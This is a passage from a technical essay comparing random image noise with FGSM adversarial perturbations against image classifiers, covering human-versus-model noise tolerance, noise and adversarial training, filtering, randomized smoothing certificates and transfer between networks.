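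Flat icons are difficult for a different reason, because they have no texture to hide the grain. The SSIM formula gives about 0.79 for a flat area with σ = 4, but only 0.09 with σ = 25. The detector could therefore miss the Opera icon while it still looked almost clean, whereas the Chrome icon needed noise that anyone would notice. Gaussian noise may still look better than salt-and-pepper noise on such an icon, but it is noticeable.

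Gaussian noise is also useless if the classifier fails only when the noise is strong enough that people fail too. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models in September 2026 with questions about computer-drawn scenes, such as stacks of blocks and gear trains. They added Gaussian noise with σ up to 40, presumably in pixel levels. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell the most, from 62.4% to 56.2%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's went from 64.1% to 64.0%.

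These small losses may understate the effect of the noise, since a model can get part of its score by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. The clear shapes in the drawings may also stay recognizable under noise better than the details of a photograph. Still, a σ of 40 is twice the level in most of the examples so far, and it barely affected several models. Smaller open models did much worse on the computer-drawn scenes in *What do your logits know?*.

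Training data is a likely reason why some newer models cope better. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that a large web dataset used to train models contains pictures much like those in ImageNet-C, including noisy ones. They therefore designed six distortions that were unlikely to appear in training data, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny unrelated photographs. Even on these, the best models they tested matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. None of the six is random pixel noise, but the result shows that we can't assume people will still recognise a distorted picture when a model no longer does.

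### How much room does Gaussian noise leave?

The useful range for Gaussian noise lies between the σ that defeats the classifier and the σ that defeats people. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, measured both limits for greyscale photographs in 16 categories. They mixed each picture $S$ with an image of pure noise $N$:

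$$T = wS + (1-w)N$$

Here $w$ is the picture's share of the mixture. The noise had a standard deviation of 255/6, or 42.5 levels, before mixing. Twenty people, who saw each mixture for 200 milliseconds, reached 50% accuracy at $w$ = 0.255 on average. Eight networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-152, needed an average $w$ of 0.535 to reach the same accuracy.

Mixing also lowers the picture's contrast, by a factor of $w$. To express the result as noise added to a picture at full contrast, divide the noise by the same factor:

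$$\sigma = 42.5 \times \frac{1-w}{w}$$

This gives 42.5 × 0.465/0.535, or about 37 levels, for the networks and 42.5 × 0.745/0.255, or about 124 levels, for people. Between these two values, a typical person recognises more than half of the pictures and a typical network fewer than half. The upper value describes the ratio of noise to contrast and isn't a practical setting, because clipping would turn about 38% of the values in a full-contrast picture black or white.

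Jang and colleagues also tested a coarse, cloud-like noise in which neighbouring pixels vary together. People needed $w$ = 0.315 and the networks needed 0.446. People therefore failed at only about 1.8 times the noise strength at which the networks failed, compared with 3.4 times for Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise, which is fine-grained and independent from pixel to pixel, thus had a wider range of strengths that fooled the networks but still let people recognise the picture. Poisson, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise are also independent from pixel to pixel, so they may share this advantage.

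The range should start much lower for FGSM, because a much smaller change can cause errors. The upper end should be about the same if people tolerate FGSM about as well as Gaussian noise of the same RMS size.

All eight networks in the experiment are old, and the range can disappear. After Jang and colleagues trained one of them, VGG-19, on noisy pictures, it needed a smaller $w$ than any of the 20 participants. Three of the 21 networks in the study by Shen and colleagues were more accurate than people in the heaviest Gaussian noise. For classifiers like these, a σ high enough to cause many errors would also make the picture unrecognisable to most viewers.

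### What would a fair test measure?

A fair test would adjust all five perturbations until people recognise the same share of pictures, say 75%, and then compare the classifier's errors. *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* used an adaptive staircase to find how much noise each viewer could tolerate in briefly shown pictures. An adaptive staircase makes the task harder after correct answers and easier after mistakes, so it settles near the viewer's limit. No viewer should see the same photograph twice, even in different versions, as in the study by Shen and colleagues.

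The distortion strengths tested should range from easy to impossible. For *LAION-C*, Li and colleagues set five levels, across which accuracy ranged from near perfect to chance. Cohen and Gilmore used the five severities of ImageNet-C and added four stronger ones, because the available test sets did not all extend to pure noise.

A comparison should also use the same pictures for people and classifiers, and report results separately for dark, flat and textured ones. In a second experiment by Jang and colleagues, pictures slowly emerged from noise until the participant felt able to name the object. Random halves of the participants agreed closely on which pictures were hardest, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation between people and a standard network was only 0.24, so choosing different pictures could change the result.

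The experiment should include current classifiers and count only pictures that they labelled correctly before the change. Each type of noise needs many random draws per picture, and FGSM needs two runs, one with full access to the classifier and one computed on a substitute network. Visibility needs a separate comparison, in which the experimenters would set each perturbation to cause the same share of classifier errors and ask viewers which altered picture looks closest to the original.

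## Do the effects last once the classifier is trained on noise or the image is filtered?

Most of the error rates so far come from undefended classifiers. Training a classifier on noisy images and filtering each image before classification both work well against random noise. Against FGSM, training on noise helps only a little, and filtering helps mainly until the attacker accounts for the filter.

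### Training on noise

Goodfellow and colleagues tested noise training in the paper that introduced FGSM. They trained maxout networks on MNIST digits with random noise, either adding or subtracting exactly ε at every pixel or drawing each change evenly from −ε to +ε. For comparison, they trained another network on FGSM digits, which is called adversarial training. Its loss gives equal weight to each clean digit and its FGSM version:

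$$\tilde{J} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,J(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,J\big(x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)\big)$$

The FGSM images have to be recomputed throughout training because the gradient changes as the network learns. The table shows how the networks performed after training on new FGSM digits with ε = 0.25.

| Training | Errors on FGSM digits | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits only | 89.4% | 97.6% |
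| Random noise of exactly ±ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random noise between −ε and +ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM digits | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training on noisy digits made almost no difference. Random changes mostly cancel out, so most noisy digits are barely harder to classify than clean ones, and the network learns little from them about which direction of change causes errors.

Ford and colleagues had a more favourable result in 2019, when they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise, drawing a new σ for each picture. This moderately improved resistance to noise and to PGD, the repeated-step attack. Adversarial training moved the nearest error further from the original picture than noise training did, but noise training did more to raise the σ that the CIFAR-10 network could tolerate.

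A later study found that noise training helped on MNIST too, so the different datasets don't explain the disagreement. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on digits with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5. Its accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.1 was 73.6%, compared with 55.8% for the same network without noise training. Their noise was at least twice as strong as that of Goodfellow and colleagues, and their attack changed each pixel by less than half as much. The networks also differed, so noise and attack strength may not fully explain the disagreement.

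The choice of measure also matters. Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error, which can double without preventing a single mistake at a large ε. On ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues used an ε of only 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level. Noise training raised ResNet-50's accuracy under this attack from 18.1% to 28.1%, but saving the altered image as an ordinary file would have erased the perturbation. The gain is therefore little evidence of how well noise training works against FGSM with an ε of several levels.

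Sutton and colleagues found even less benefit. They trained networks to tell two CIFAR-10 categories apart, adding uniform noise that ranged up to the full difference between black and white. Averaged over the nine pairs of categories they report, a gradient-based attack fooled the networks on about 90% of the test pictures the networks had labelled correctly, whether they were trained without noise or with the strongest noise. Training with the strongest noise also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from about 93% to 84%.

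The attack could use an RMS change of up to 23 levels, so its success rate might not show better resistance to weaker attacks. But the average change it needed barely grew, from about 4.2 levels to 4.6, and with the mildest training noise it fell to about 2.4.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training gives much better protection, but it lowers accuracy on clean pictures. In the ImageNet comparison by Rusak and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled 58.5% of pictures correctly under the quarter-level attack and 60.5% of clean pictures. The ordinary network labelled 75.2% of the clean pictures correctly, about 15 points more.

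On MNIST, adversarial training even reduced Goodfellow and colleagues' error rate on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. However, their 17.9% error rate applies only to single-step FGSM, and a network can learn to resist that attack without resisting stronger ones. Ford and colleagues mention adversarially trained ImageNet networks that were only minimally more robust to PGD.

Adversarial training can raise or lower a classifier's accuracy under random noise. Ford and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy from 59.3% to 82.8% under Poisson noise and from 62.8% to 81.8% under speckle. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 from 96.9% to 78.2%. They link the drop to earlier evidence that the MNIST network had learned to apply a threshold to its input, treating each pixel as either ink or blank. A threshold removes small changes, but noise large enough to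 cross it turns a blank pixel into full ink.

### Does training on one noise protect against another?

Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that training on one type of noise helped very little with another. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on different combinations of distortions to sort pictures into 16 categories. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. They trained two more networks on every distortion except one of these noises. Accuracy on the omitted noise was only 11–14%, compared with 6.25% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

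Rusak and colleagues found the opposite two years later. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with noise added to half of the images. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severities, and includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Test noise | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Speckle training | Gaussian training, σ = 0.5 |
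|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 29% | 21% | 55% | 58% |
| Poisson | 27% | 19% | 58% | 59% |
| Impulse (salt-and-pepper) | 24% | 12% | 49% | 57% |

The impulse row is the best test of whether noise training carries over to other kinds of noise, because impulse noise is the least like the noise used in training. Both kinds of noise training still at least doubled accuracy on impulse noise. Gaussian training also raised average accuracy on distortions other than noise from 42.3% to 47.1%, and hardly affected accuracy on clean pictures.

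Ford and colleagues saw a similar carry-over between noise types on CIFAR-10, where training on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1 raised accuracy under impulse noise from 53.3% to 81.5%.

Rusak and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the much stronger noise in the 2018 study. Its salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels, compared with at most 27% in ImageNet-C. The study also reduced contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which made the noise harder to see through. But noise strength during training can't be the whole explanation, since Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 is also severe, at about 89 levels after clipping. Rusak and colleagues may also have benefited from starting with a trained network and keeping half of the pictures clean. The networks in the 2018 study had to learn the categories and the distortions together, from about a fifth of the usual ImageNet pictures.

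Most comparisons of the five perturbations use moderate noise, for which the later results are the better guide. Training a classifier on Gaussian noise probably also makes Poisson, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise less effective, so an attacker gains little by switching from one noise to another.

This experiment is harder to run on current models because their web training data may already include noisy pictures. A good result on a supposedly unfamiliar noise would then prove little about carry-over.

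The benefit of noise training can also depend on small details such as JPEG compression. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise directly, but only 10% accurate on the published files, which were JPEG-compressed after the same kind of noise was added. The two versions look almost the same to a person. The network trained by Rusak and colleagues did much better on the compressed files, so other training methods can avoid most of this loss.

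### Filtering random noise

A median filter replaces each pixel's value with the middle one of the values around it. With a 3-by-3 pixel window, it sorts nine values and keeps the fifth. A black or white dot ends up at one end of the sorted list, so the filter discards it.

In a flat grey area, the filter outputs black or white only if at least five of the nine values in its window have turned that colour. This leaves about one value in 15,000 black or white at a noise density of 10%, and about 0.7% of values at 27%, the strongest setting in ImageNet-C. The filter also deletes details that are only one pixel wide, since a thin line fills only three of the nine pixels in the window. That hardly matters in a large photograph, but it could remove the strokes that distinguish two small icons.

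Gaussian noise has no such outliers to discard, but averaging reduces it. The mean of nine independent values has a third of their standard deviation, so a 3-by-3 averaging filter reduces noise with σ = 20 levels to 6.7 levels. A median filter reduces it to about 8.2. Averaging works equally well on Poisson and speckle noise where the brightness is fairly even, because these are also independent from pixel to pixel and average zero before clipping. It works less well on salt-and-pepper noise, because it turns a dot that is off by 128 levels into a nine-pixel patch that is off by 14.

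Averaging blurs the image, which can also cause errors. The ordinary ResNet-50 was only 39% accurate on the out-of-focus images in ImageNet-C. Filtering is therefore safest when the classifier was trained on filtered images.

### Filtering FGSM

A filter that averages neighbouring pixels also weakens FGSM if the signs of neighbouring changes are unrelated. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, and with the filter written as a matrix $F$, the score of an altered picture is

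$$w \cdot F(x + \eta) = w \cdot Fx + (F^{\mathsf T} w) \cdot \eta$$

The perturbation $\eta$ now acts on the averaged weights $F^{\mathsf T} w$, while ordinary FGSM still uses the signs of $w$. Suppose all weights are the same size and their signs are random. A 3-by-3 filter gives each pixel a ninth of its former weight, and its eight neighbours' contributions cancel on average. FGSM therefore keeps about 11% of its effect, while Gaussian noise keeps 33%.

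An attacker who knows about the filter can treat it as part of the classifier and compute the gradient through both. The signs then match those of the averaged weights, and FGSM keeps 27% of its original effect. The table gives the results for a 224-by-224-pixel image.

| | No filter | Filter unknown to the attacker | Filter included in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of FGSM, compared with no filter | 100% | 11% | 27% |
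| Effect of Gaussian noise, compared with no filter | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| FGSM divided by typical Gaussian noise | 388 | 129 | about 318 |

So the filter weakens FGSM more than it weakens noise, but FGSM remains much more effective than noise even if the attacker doesn't know about the filter. This calculation assumes the finest possible perturbation, which is the best case for the filter. If neighbouring weights tend to have the same sign, averaging barely changes the perturbation. Real attacks don't depend on fine patterns either, since PGD limited to coarse patterns fooled vision-language models almost as often as PGD limited to fine ones.

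More elaborate filters have also failed. Ford and colleagues list several published defences for ImageNet classifiers, including JPEG compression, rounding to fewer brightness levels, noise removal with a trained network, and random resizing. These had seemed to work because they left the attack without a useful gradient, but the errors remained, and attacks designed around the defences still exposed them. None of the defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, and Ford and colleagues suggest testing for this improvement as a simple check on any new defence.

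### Gaussian noise as a defence

Randomised smoothing uses Gaussian noise to protect a classifier. It makes many noisy copies of a picture, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter prove in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no perturbation with an $L_2$ size below

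$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer. $R$ is the certified radius. If all the other labels together count as the runner-up, then $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, the version in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021).

The proof is based on the classifier that a given perturbation would harm most. Among all classifiers with the same $p_A$, this one has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If the perturbation has length $d$, the share of noisy copies that keep the original label falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $d = R$. Every other classifier with the same $p_A$ keeps at least this share. Ford and colleagues use the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error, but for the smoothed classifier it is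 a guarantee.

With σ = 0.25, or about 64 levels, and $p_A$ = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. On a 224 by 224 colour picture, this covers FGSM only up to ε = 0.38 levels. It also covers changing one mid-grey value to black or white, but not two. On the smaller pictures in CIFAR-10, the same radius covers FGSM up to about 2.7 levels.

Covering FGSM with ε = 1 level on the larger picture would require a radius of 1.52, and so a σ of about 0.65 at the same $p_A$. That much noise makes classification harder. A network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested on ImageNet pictures with σ = 0.6 labelled 59.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.9% for an ordinary network on clean pictures. A vote over many noisy copies would probably do somewhat better than 59.7%.

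Randomized smoothing depends on noise training, since a classifier that fails on noisy copies of an image can't produce a reliable vote. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) calls training on Gaussian noise the most intuitive way to prepare a classifier for this. Noise training is therefore useful against FGSM if noise is also added to the images the classifier receives in operation.

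Sutton and colleagues object that defences based on random samples are inefficient, because the number of samples needed to find even one harmful perturbation by chance can grow exponentially with the size of the picture. A certificate needs only an estimate of $p_A$, not an example of a harmful perturbation. But the objection does apply to large radii. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, one can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 2.46σ. Using 100,000 copies raises the limit to only 3.81σ, about 1.5 times as large.

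### Does the perturbation work on another classifier?

An attacker without access to the target model can compute an FGSM perturbation on a substitute model. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

| FGSM computed on | Errors of the ordinary network | Errors of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
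| Adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

The attack was less than half as successful against the ordinary network when the perturbations were computed from the adversarially trained network instead. Perturbations computed from the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained network slightly more often than those computed from its own gradient. That gradient may have become less reliable for finding the trained network's errors, which would be another reason not to take 17.9% as its true error rate.

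A perturbation can transfer even if the two networks' gradients agree only a little, because in the linear calculation FGSM needs only slightly more than half of its signs correct to do better than random noise of the same RMS size. With half correct, it does no better than the noise, which is roughly the worst outcome for FGSM unless the target's weights oppose the substitute's.

Random noise isn't computed for a particular network, so it has no such advantage to lose. Its effect still varies between networks, as the effect of Poisson noise did in Athreya and Rosen's test, so an attacker who has tuned σ on one classifier can't assume that the same value will be enough for the next.

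### Against an opponent who adapts

Random noise can be tuned slightly to a classifier. Rusak and colleagues trained a small network to generate the noise that would harm a ResNet-50 most. The network drew the noise independently for every pixel, without using the picture as input. Its training used the classifier's gradient, so it required access to the classifier, as FGSM does. The next table shows the median strength at which the noise caused an error, converted to an RMS change for a 224 by 224 picture.

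| Training of the classifier | Gaussian noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26 levels | 10 levels |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 49 levels | 21 levels |
| Learned noise, updated during training | 90 levels | 63 levels |

Choosing the best noise reduced the change needed to fool the classifier by a factor of about 2.5. Part of this reduction may come from shifting a pixel's three colour values together, which can account for a factor of up to √3, or 1.7, when the score is linear. Uniform noise needed almost the same strength as Gaussian noise, as the linear calculation predicts. Training the classifier against the generator raised the strength needed, even for learned noise, to 63 levels, which anyone would notice, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures, which stayed at 76%.

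Salt-and-pepper noise is the easiest of the four to undo, because a median filter removes nearly all of it at moderate densities. Gaussian, Poisson and speckle noise survive filtering better, but training the classifier on either Gaussian or speckle noise weakens the effect of all three. The attacker can then only add more noise, up to the amount people will tolerate.

FGSM's effect lasts better than that of the four noise types when the attacker has access to the classifier and can act after the defender, because the attacker can compute a new gradient for the filtered or retrained system. Of the defences considered here, only adversarial training greatly reduces the new gradient's effect, and an attacker would then do better with PGD than with a single step. If the defender acts last, FGSM loses much of its lead, because the defender can filter or train on a fixed set of FGSM images from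 an old network, just as they can with any other distortion.
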